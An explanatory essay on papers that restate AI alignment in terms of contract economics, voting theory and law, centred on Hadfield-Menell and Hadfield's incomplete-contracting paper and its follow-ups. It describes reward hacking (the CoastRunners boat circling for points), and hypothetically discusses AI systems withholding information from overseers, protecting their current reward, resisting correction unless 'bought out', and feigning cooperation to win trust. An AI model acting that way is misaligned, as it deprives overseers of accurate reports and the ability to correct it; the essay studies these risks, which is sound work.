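# Papers that connect AI alignment to economics, law and philosophy

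## Alignment, contracts, voting and legal rules: the basic terms

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as the relevant people intend or value. The problem is fairly new to computer scientists, but parts of it resemble problems that other fields have long studied. Economists have studied for decades how an employer can get an employee to do what the employer wants. Mathematicians have worked since the eighteenth century on how a group with conflicting wishes can reach one decision, and judges routinely apply written rules to cases that the rules' writers did not foresee. Since 2018, a number of authors have restated alignment problems in the terms of economics, law, game theory and moral philosophy, in what we can call "bridging papers". Following these papers requires some vocabulary from both AI and the other fields, beginning with how an AI system gets its goal.

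### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. A reward function gives its actions or outputs numerical scores during training, and the program adjusts to get higher total scores. Reward misspecification is the gap between what the reward function scores and what people value, and it means that training pushes the program towards the wrong thing.

The usual example is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a video game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well the program raced.

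The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program didn't need to finish the race to score, on average, 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly in finding a high-scoring way to play, and the score is probably a decent measure for a person who is trying to win the race anyway. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a "shaping reward", an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and warns that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward depends only on the change in some fixed measure of the boat's position, so a boat that returns to where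 it started gains nothing overall, but the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including having people judge the program's behaviour. They thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model on a score learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. It suits tasks where people know good behaviour when they see it but could not write down a rule for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work for Atari games and simulated robots. Their procedure has three parts, which run side by side:

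1. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
2. A neural network learns to score behaviour in such a way that the scores predict the person's choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the program so that it earns a higher predicted score. The changed program then supplies new clips to compare.

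The learned score in step 2 depends on an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If clips $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers did not see how to write a reward function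 by hand.

For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds a stage at the start. Developers first teach the model to respond to instructions, then collect comparisons and fit the score to them, and then train the model to score highly. Lambert adds that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics, where they can check the answer directly and don't need people's opinions of it.

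According to Lambert, RLHF does not get rid of reward misspecification, because the learned score is "at best a proxy objective" and a model that trains too hard against it goes wrong. In the boat example, the error lay in a rule that the researchers had adopted from the game, whereas with RLHF it can lie in who made the comparisons, what they could see, and how well the network generalised from their choices to outputs that nobody had compared.

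### Delegation and contracts

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. A homeowner who hires a painter is a principal, and the painter is an agent. (AI researchers also say "agent" for any program that acts, including the boat. The two senses overlap enough to cause trouble.)

A complete contract specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible circumstance. A bet on a coin toss comes close, with two outcomes and a payment for each. An incomplete contract leaves some circumstances out. Most real contracts are incomplete, including some that look finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The order doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop or a delivery of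 rotten peas. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Ellingsen (2016) explains in *Popular information*, written for the Nobel Prize's website, that if a contract cannot specify what the parties should do in some future event, it has to specify who will have the right to decide.

Other difficulties come from what the principal cannot observe. One is moral hazard, a problem of hidden action, which Ellingsen illustrates with vehicle insurance. A driver whose policy covers every loss may become careless, and the insurer cannot see each careless act. So the insurer makes the driver pay part of any claim, although careful drivers who have accidents must then pay too. Ellingsen traces the problem to a conflict of interests and imperfect observation. The insurer could cover accidents in full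 without harm if drivers were equally careful whoever paid, or if it could see every careless act and refuse to pay for recklessness.

Adverse selection is a problem of hidden information in which the principal cannot observe what kind of agent it is choosing. Econlib's *George A. Akerlof* summarises the textbook example, the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are worth 10,000 dollars and half are worth 4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, 7,000, so the owners of good cars keep them. Once buyers expect only lemons to be on sale, the price falls to 4,000.

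Insurers face both adverse selection and moral hazard. Customers know more than the company about their own accident risk, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in its *Press release* (2001) on Akerlof's Nobel prize. This is adverse selection, and it exists before anyone signs a contract. Moral hazard arises after signing, when the customer is driving.

### Voting, games and legal rules

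Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates why this is difficult with a paradox that Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a third of a group prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, another third prefers $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, and the last third prefers $z$ to $x$ and $x$ to $y$. Two-thirds majorities then favour $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, so no option beats both of the others.

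Game theory studies situations where each party's outcome depends on what the others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists chess, elections and wage bargaining as examples. In each, a sensible player has to predict what the others will do, knowing that they are trying to predict what she will do.

Jurisprudence here means the philosophy of law. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Jurisprudence*, it covers the general character of legal rules and systems, what makes a law valid, and how lawyers and judges reason about and interpret the law. A simple question of interpretation is whether a restaurant's "no dogs" rule applies to guide dogs.

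### Why anyone wanted a translation

Much early writing on alignment appeared on internet forums and in the reports of research institutes, and the writers developed their own vocabulary. "Corrigibility" means a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. "Inner alignment" concerns whether a trained system pursues the objective that its designers trained it on. Neither term appears in economics textbooks. Sometimes only the labels differed. *Voting Theory*, Ravid's entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), gives "social choice theory" as an alternative name for the subject.

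The older fields already had results that alignment researchers could use. When the boat circled its lagoon in 2016, Condorcet's paradox was more than two centuries old. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell had worked out in 1979 how to tie pay to performance when the employer cannot see the employee's effort, and Oliver Hart's work on incomplete contracts had begun in the mid-1980s. If alignment is partly a problem of delegation, researchers who ignore this literature risk spending years rediscovering its results. The connection could also bring economists and lawyers into alignment research, since they are more likely to help with a problem they recognise as their own. These hopes were reasonable, but whether a given paper fulfils them depends a good deal on what it borrowed from the older fields.

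### Words, models and results

An author can borrow words, a model and its assumptions, or a proven result from another field. Only a borrowed model or result lets the reader infer something new.

Moral hazard is a poor label for the boat's circling. The agent did serve itself at its principal's expense, but moral hazard involves hidden action, and the researchers could watch every turn the boat made. The economic advice doesn't carry over either. Ellingsen reports that the harder it is to observe a manager's effort, the less her pay should depend on performance. That conclusion comes from models of employees who dislike risk, whereas a standard reinforcement learning program maximises its expected total reward regardless of risk. So calling the circling moral hazard is no reason to weaken the boat's reward. An incomplete contract is a closer comparison, but its assumptions also need to be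 checked.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF borrows, assumes that every output has a single score and that choices depend only on differences between scores. It therefore cannot represent Condorcet's cycle, because no three numbers can satisfy $r_x > r_y > r_z > r_x$. The best-fitting scores for the choices of the group in Condorcet's cycle are all equal, so they predict an even split on every pair, but the people split two to one each time.

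*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of a borrowed result, a theorem about what Bradley–Terry training does when people disagree. The theorem shows that the learned scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. In this setting, the Borda count ranks an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose that 60 percent of people rank three answers $a$, $b$, $c$ in that order and 40 percent rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. Answer $a$ wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each of the other two. Answer $b$ wins 40 percent of its comparisons against $a$ and all of them against $c$, an average of 70 percent. The training therefore scores $b$ highest, although 60 percent of people prefer $a$ to $b$.

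The theorem assumes that, for every pair of answers, the true share of people who prefer one to the other is known, and that each answer can receive any score independently of the rest. As Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, real training satisfies neither condition, because developers collect comparisons for a small sample of answers and fit one network to all of them.

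## Reward functions as incomplete contracts, 2018

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield, who worked on law and economics at the University of Southern California, released *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* in April 2018. A condensed version followed at a conference on AI and ethics in January 2019.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract because both fix in advance what each action will earn. A complete contract would align a worker's incentives with the employer's aims in every situation, and a perfect reward function would do the same for a program. Since complete contracts are rarely possible, economists study how to write good incomplete ones, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI researchers take the same approach to reward functions.

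### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

The paper matches six reasons why contracts are incomplete with six reasons why rewards are misspecified. In slightly plainer words, they are:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Nobody can think of every circumstance, so the system causes harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
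| Some facts are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to an enforcer | Some rewards pose learning problems that nobody has solved |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | The designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| The parties behave strategically | Designers hide information from the system, or the system protects its current reward |

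The top two rows of the table apply easily to reward functions. OpenAI's researchers didn't foresee how an agent would exploit the lagoon in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and ruling out every such exploit in advance would have taken more work than most people want to put into a game.

The third row is a looser match. A homeowner may know that her painter was careless but be unable to prove it in court, so a contract clause requiring care would be of little use to her. The AI counterpart is a reward that no known technique can get a system to learn. Better algorithms could solve that problem, but they wouldn't help the homeowner, because an outsider still couldn't verify what she knows.

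Just as two companies can sensibly sign a rough contract now and improve it when they know more, a developer can release a system with a rough reward function and improve it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the developer then has to weigh the risks of releasing now against the better information that a delay might bring. Companies can also leave a gap in a contract for a third party, such as a judge, to fill. The paper doesn't identify who would do this for an AI system, and it leaves open whether robots will need legal institutions of their own.

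The two sides of the last row hardly match. A seller who knows about a rare defect may keep quiet during negotiations, because asking for a clause on defects would reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that programs don't negotiate their rewards, so they fill the AI side with two other things. One is "adversarial blinding", in which designers hide from a learning system which setting its training data came from (a simulation, say) because it then copes better with a new setting. This involves no opponent. The other is "reward preservation", in which a robot expects people to rewrite its reward function and withholds information to keep the old one. That would be strategic behaviour in the economist's sense, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were thinking of systems more advanced than those of 2018.

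From these parallels they draw their main claim, that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which sets up its own optimisation problem, describes the 2018 work as "mostly a conceptual framework", which seems fair. Some reward functions are also close to complete, such as a point for winning at chess, just as some contracts are, such as a bet on a coin toss. The claim is far more convincing for a household robot, which will meet situations that nobody listed. Its designers should expect gaps in the reward and plan for them, rather than treat each failure as a mistake in an otherwise correct reward.

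### An agent whose goal the designer chooses

Employees want things before anyone hires them, perhaps money, rest or interesting work, and the contract has to align those wants with the employer's aims. An AI system's designer chooses the system's goal, or at least tries to, so it isn't obvious why the system would need incentives to behave well.

This is the weakest point of the comparison, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise it themselves. They answer that the designer has to express the choice through a stated reward function, which may differ from what the designer wants. In theory, developers can override any such difference. But once they have started training a system on the wrong reward, and perhaps deployed it, the system is pursuing something other than what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a strategic game in which each side pursues its own goals, even at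 the other's expense.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of strategic behavior. A "weakly strategic" system is any system whose stated reward differs from what people value, such as the circling boat. A "strongly strategic" system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The authors call their suggestions for strongly strategic systems more speculative, because nobody knew whether or how such systems would develop.

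The answer does establish a conflict of goals, and some of the economics requires only that. But an employee differs from a program in other ways. She can turn the job down, so the contract must offer her at least as much as her next best option. Her wants also stay roughly the same when the employer changes her bonus, whereas retraining a program on a new reward can change its goals.

The answer also assumes that a trained system pursues its stated reward function, which researchers on inner alignment doubt. But if they are right, the comparison with an employee improves, because a system that leaves early training with its own tendencies is more like a new hire. A later reward has to work on those tendencies. The condensed 2019 version keeps the split between weakly and strongly strategic AI but drops the objection and the answer to it.

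### Selling the firm to the agent

The first idea the paper borrows from economics concerns property rights. Hart (2016), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that he and Sanford Grossman began in 1983 with the puzzle of why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it.

Suppose a parts maker could build a machine useful to only one carmaker. Once the machine exists, the carmaker can demand a lower price because the parts maker has nobody else to sell to. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains that the investor may invest only if both activities belong to the same firm. Grossman and Hart's 1986 model also accounted for the costs of merging. Ownership brings "residual control rights", the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and a party that gives up those rights has less reason to invest. In Hart's view,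 these rights have a best allocation, as any other good does. Joint profit is highest when they go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter more.

Sometimes the best solution may be to sell the firm to the agent. A taxi driver who buys his cab keeps the fares and pays for repairs, so he has good reason to drive well even when no one is watching. The sale works fully only if he doesn't mind the risk and can afford the price.

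Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI version of the sale. Designers of a system that tags photographs on a social network could reward it for accurate tags and also for the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting staff and avoiding bad publicity. Google's software had tagged Black people as gorillas, which they think probably hurt the company on all of those wider measures. A system that "owned" those results would have had an incentive to avoid the mistake.

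This borrowed idea achieves less than it seems to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate selling the firm with giving the robot the true human utility function, which they concede is already the central challenge of alignment. The taxi driver receives his fares without anyone having to define them, but an AI system's designers still have to choose what to measure, and advertising revenue is a proxy just as the boat's points were. Wider feedback may still have some value, because the press can report a scandal before a tagging score reflects it. But a company's recruitment figures change for many reasons, and a program would struggle to learn from them which tag was wrong.

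The theory was also less settled than the paper implies. A VoxEU article on Hart reports that he largely abandoned residual control rights in his later work because of an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. "Selling the firm" does not appear in the 2019 version.

### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

The idea borrowed from economics about multi-tasking is stronger, because it comes with a proven result. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract when an important part of the job cannot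 be measured.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that a teacher chooses an amount $a$ of test preparation, which the school can measure, and an amount $b$ of creative teaching, which it can't. The effort costs her

$$\frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{b^2}{2} + \frac{ab}{2}.$$

The last term means that more of one activity makes the other more tiring. She also enjoys teaching, and values each activity at 1 per unit. The school gains $a + 3b$. If it pays a bonus of $s$ per unit of $a$, her best choice satisfies

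$$a + \frac{b}{2} = 1 + s, \qquad b + \frac{a}{2} = 1,$$

which gives $a = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{4s}{3}$ and $b = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{2s}{3}$. For three values of the bonus:

| Bonus per unit of $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | School's gain before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (a penalty) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The bonus triples test preparation and eliminates creative teaching, which leaves the school worse off. The school also owes the teacher 2 in bonuses, which uses up the whole gain unless it cuts her basic salary. It would do better to penalise test preparation, because each extra unit of test preparation ($a$) displaces half a unit of creative teaching ($b$), so the school loses 1.5 to gain 1. If creative teaching were worth less than 2 per unit to the school, a bonus would raise its gain. If the two activities supported each other, so that the last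 term in the cost had a minus sign, a bonus for test preparation would increase both.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. Speed is easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is not. If the designers have only an unreliable reward for cooperative driving, they may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the car responds to the one for cooperation. In some cases they should leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

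This lesson can apply to a program that is indifferent to risk, because Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of the fixed-wage result for a building contractor who is also indifferent to risk. The older advice about hidden effort depends on an agent who dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom say openly that their model also relies on the teacher doing some unpaid creative teaching because she likes it. That assumption fails for a program that gets a reward of $s$ per unit of $a$ and has no other objective. With the same costs, the program chooses $a = s$ and $b = 0$ for any positive reward. Weakening the reward therefore reduces the measured work without producing any unmeasured work. Likewise, giving fewer points per target would not have sent the boat to the finish line.

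The lesson therefore applies only to systems that already have some tendency to do the unmeasured task. In the car, this tendency comes from the unreliable second reward, and in a language model it could come from earlier training. At the other extreme, if the designer gives the system exactly the right objective, the best contract in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has no incentive pay, because principal and agent already want the same thing. The multi-tasking model is useful between these extremes, where many real systems probably lie. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) later applied it formally to AI systems.

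### Authority, signals and renegotiation

The remaining ideas borrowed from economics concern strongly strategic AI. One comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who must approve every software purchase but knows nothing about software has formal authority but little real authority.

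In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. If the boss finds out which project suits her best, she picks it. If she finds out nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests, since a random choice could be a disaster. The subordinate's research therefore matters only when the boss is uninformed. Suppose his favourite project is worth 10 to him. If she has a 20 percent chance of being informed, finding that project is worth 8 to him on average. At 80 percent, it is worth only 2 and he will put in less effort, so the boss can sometimes gain by staying uninformed.

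Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that an AI system's behaviour may depend on what it believes people know and on how often they have stepped in before. Designers might then face a trade-off between gathering the information they need for oversight and getting the best performance. The authors also ask whether people could hold information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores.

Aghion and Tirole limit their result to initiative, where the boss wants the subordinate to discover good options. They say that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking always improves behaviour. A developer who wants to stop a program from deleting files without permission is in this position, and should check as much as possible.

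The model also covers withheld information. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from his boss's prefers not to tell her things that would help her investigate. If he has the final say, he no longer has this reason for silence, because she can't overrule him. This supports the worry that a misaligned AI system would withhold information from its overseers. Few people would accept the same remedy for AI, because it would mean giving a misaligned system the final say.

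The paper draws on Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) for the problem of telling good agents from bad ones. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. An amount $y$ of education costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net only 0.5 by getting the education, so she takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker would net 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can then tell the groups apart, even though the workers learn nothing from education in this model. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works, but below 1 everyone would get the education, so the employer couldn't use it to distinguish them.

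Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a similar test for AI. When people replace a robot's chosen action with their own, a badly aligned robot loses more by its own measure than a well-aligned one. Willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a sign of alignment. They warn that just counting the requests would be a poor test, because a robot could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with people. The 2019 version omits this warning.

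If the higher wage in Spence's example were 10 instead of 2, the threshold would have to exceed 9 to keep the less productive workers out. Similarly, a misaligned system with a lot to gain from people's trust would put up with a lot of corrections to get it. The test works only if such a system loses more by asking for input than it gains from being trusted, and there is no obvious way to measure either.

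The last idea the paper borrows from economics is renegotiation. When the parties to a contract discover that it calls for the wrong action, the principal usually has to pay the agent to accept a new one, and the old contract determines how much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may similarly have to "buy out" a strongly strategic AI system to correct its reward. Suppose a robot expects 100 points under its present reward, and the behaviour required by the new reward would earn only 30 points under the present one. The robot will resist the change unless people make up the other 70. If the original reward had been capped at 40 points, they would need to make up only 10. The original reward function therefore affects how hard it will be to replace, and designers can plan for this.

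This is sensible advice, but the reason for the payment is different for a robot. An employee has a legal right to refuse changes to her contract. A robot has no such right, so its designers need to pay it to accept changes only if it can resist them. The paper also mentions an alternative that needs no payment. A system that is uncertain about its true reward, and treats people as a source of information about it, may welcome correction.

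### The vase and the implied term

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the deeper lessons come from law. They illustrate these lessons with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward function does not cover vases, so the robot knocks it over.

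Now suppose a person takes the same job. Her written contract pays her for each box and contains nothing about vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the implied terms of her contract, which are obligations that law or custom adds to the written ones. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, and other employers may hear about it. She may also feel guilty.

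Implied terms protect both sides. The employer can hire the worker without listing every fragile object in the building, because he can count on her to work out that breaking things is wrong. She can rely on a court or the community not to invent unreasonable duties, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out. Both are willing to sign an incomplete contract because they know a fairly neutral process will fill the gaps.

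The robot has nothing comparable to rely on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on such normative resources from outside the task's reward function (roughly, a community's rules and its ways of judging conduct).

They think the robot needs the worker's ability to predict what the community would condemn in each case. They consider it as impossible to write a community's values into the robot as to write a complete contract, because the right action depends so much on context. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that it is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods. A general instruction to disturb the surroundings as little as possible, a remedy under discussion at the time, would fail when the robot can't deliver urgent boxes in time without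 breaking the vase.

The robot also needs a reason to act on the prediction. Fines and lost jobs don't transfer easily to machines. But people also punish themselves through guilt and shame, and the authors see a natural counterpart in AI design. The robot would lose reward whenever it predicts that people would judge its action, in context, to be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that learning norms differs from learning what people prefer. A norm is a pattern in how a group behaves and what it punishes, whereas preferences belong to individuals. Breaking the vase could be wrong because it belongs to the employer's neighbour, even though the employer may not care about it. RLHF learns from individual comparisons, so it captures such a norm only to the extent that the people making the comparisons apply it.

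The legal half uses an explanation of how incomplete contracts work in practice, not a theorem, and the paper contains no algorithm or experiment to support the conjecture. But the legal half does cover where the missing terms come from, which the economic half leaves out. The prediction part also looks easier now than in 2018, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about what people condemn.

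Making a robot act on its predictions of human judgement is harder than training it to make them. The predictions would become part of its reward, and people would have to train the robot to predict from examples that can't cover every case. A robot that optimised hard for this reward could find actions that it wrongly predicts people would accept, much as a language model can exploit errors in the reward model used in RLHF.

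## What later research did with the contract comparison, 2019 to 2026

After their 2018 paper on incomplete contracts, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and various colleagues added the theorems and experiments it lacked. They developed the economic half of the paper into a theorem about systems that optimise an incomplete objective, and the legal half into simulations of how groups maintain their rules. Other researchers also used the contract comparison, and by 2026 one group had trained a language model using a theory of law enforcement from economics.

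### The cost of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it is harmful to optimise an objective that covers only part of what people value. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Physical limits force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only $J < L$ of these attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit to maximise the proxy.

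If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

That may be harmless if the floor is tolerable. The main theorem covers the cases where it isn't. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take the person down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

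1. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which means closed and bounded.)
2. A missing attribute has a low enough floor.

The theorem also has a converse. If condition 1 fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

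A made-up example with two attributes shows what the conditions do. Suppose a company that runs a video site values watch time $x$ and its users' well-being $y$ equally, so its utility is $x + y$. The highest attainable well-being is $y = 10 - x^2/10$, so each extra unit of watch time reduces it by more than the last. The company rewards the site's ranking system for watch time alone.

| Watch time | Well-being | Utility |
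|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 100 | −990 | −890 |

The proxy works well at first, and anyone who stopped checking at $x = 5$ would think it was a good one. How bad the final outcome is depends on how low well-being can fall. If it can't fall below 7.5, the system stops at the best possible point, but if it can fall to −990, the system lowers it to that level. The outcome also depends on Condition 1. If each unit of watch time always reduced well-being by half a unit, utility would be $10 + x/2$ and would rise forever, even though the proxy would be just as incomplete.

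Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes and a proxy that includes two of them. Utility rose and then fell whichever two they included. The example illustrates their theorem but isn't independent evidence for it, since they chose the utility and the trade-offs. The theorem describes what happens in the limit as optimisation continues indefinitely, and a system that engineers retrain every month may never approach that limit.

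This kind of failure is described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For one type of case, the theorem specifies the conditions for failure and how bad it will get, which Goodhart's law does not. In the example, the site measures watch time perfectly, and all the harm comes from what it left out. Noisy measures and people who game them cause harm in other ways. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

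### Impact limits and regular updates

The paper proves that two remedies work within the model. One is to make the robot leave every missing attribute unchanged. If the proxy matches the person's utility while those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But the robot then has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The rule can also block useful trades. In the video example, a system that must keep well-being at 10 can't add any watch time.

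The other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might wreck a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an "efficient" robot, which reduces a missing attribute only as far as the proxy gains from it. They then define an attribute's sensitivity as

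$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is utility and $C$ measures how much of the available resources a state uses up. Sensitivity is roughly how much the person gains by spending a little more on attribute $i$. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. The person can therefore let the robot run for a while, recalculate and issue a new proxy, as long as the robot doesn't move too fast for her to keep up.

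In the video example, well-being always has a sensitivity of 1 and watch time has a sensitivity of $5/x$. At $x = 2$, watch time's sensitivity is 2.5, so the site should reward watch time. At $x = 5$, the two sensitivities are equal and the site should stop. If it has overshot to $x = 10$, watch time's sensitivity is only 0.5, so the site should reward well-being instead. With more attributes, regular updates alone may stop short of the best state, but the paper shows that regular updates combined with impact limits reach it.

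The guarantee assumes that the person can see the current state of the world and knows what she cares about most in it, including the things she couldn't put in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call community well-being extremely challenging to measure. An economist would regard that difficulty, which the model leaves out, as the main problem.

The paper takes its motivation and some of its vocabulary from contract economics, but develops its own model and proofs. The robot in the model does not bargain or hide anything, and its only objective is the proxy. The periodic updates resemble planned renegotiation, except that the robot accepts every new objective. The nearest economic result is Holmstrom and Milgrom's on multitasking, which shows that a bonus for measured work can crowd out unmeasured work.

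Later work found that a proxy can fail badly even if it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, an agent that moves on to the real goal gets a large reward but then spends a very long time in a state that gives little. Staying at the instrumental goal gives more reward on average, so the agent never leaves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with others on limiting how hard a system optimises, which is sensible because the harm in their theorem appears late in the optimisation.

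### Silly rules

The legal half of the 2018 paper argued that a robot must predict what a community would condemn. The robot would often have to learn this by watching people, and some of the rules they follow have no obvious point. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) called a rule a "silly rule" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. They presented this paper in January 2019 at the same conference as the condensed contract paper.

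Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers and use only dark ones. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that copied only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the group's rules. One man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows too long is mocked, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

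To explain why groups keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted a model of legal order that Hadfield had published with Barry Weingast in 2012. They simulated groups of 100 members, some of whom always punish violations and the rest never do. In each encounter, a potential rule-breaker obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. A silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the potential rule-breaker obeys and loses 1 otherwise, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group punishes. Members don't know the share of punishers, but they learn about it from each encounter and can leave the group permanently.

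Silly rules give members extra chances to find out who punishes, and the only thing at stake is the small loss that punishers accept to signal that they punish. These chances matter most when members are unsure how many others punish. Suppose a member estimates that 60 percent of the group does. If her estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 past encounters, one bad encounter lowers it to 59 percent. If it rests on the equivalent of only two, one bad encounter lowers it to 40 percent, and leaving the group starts to look sensible.

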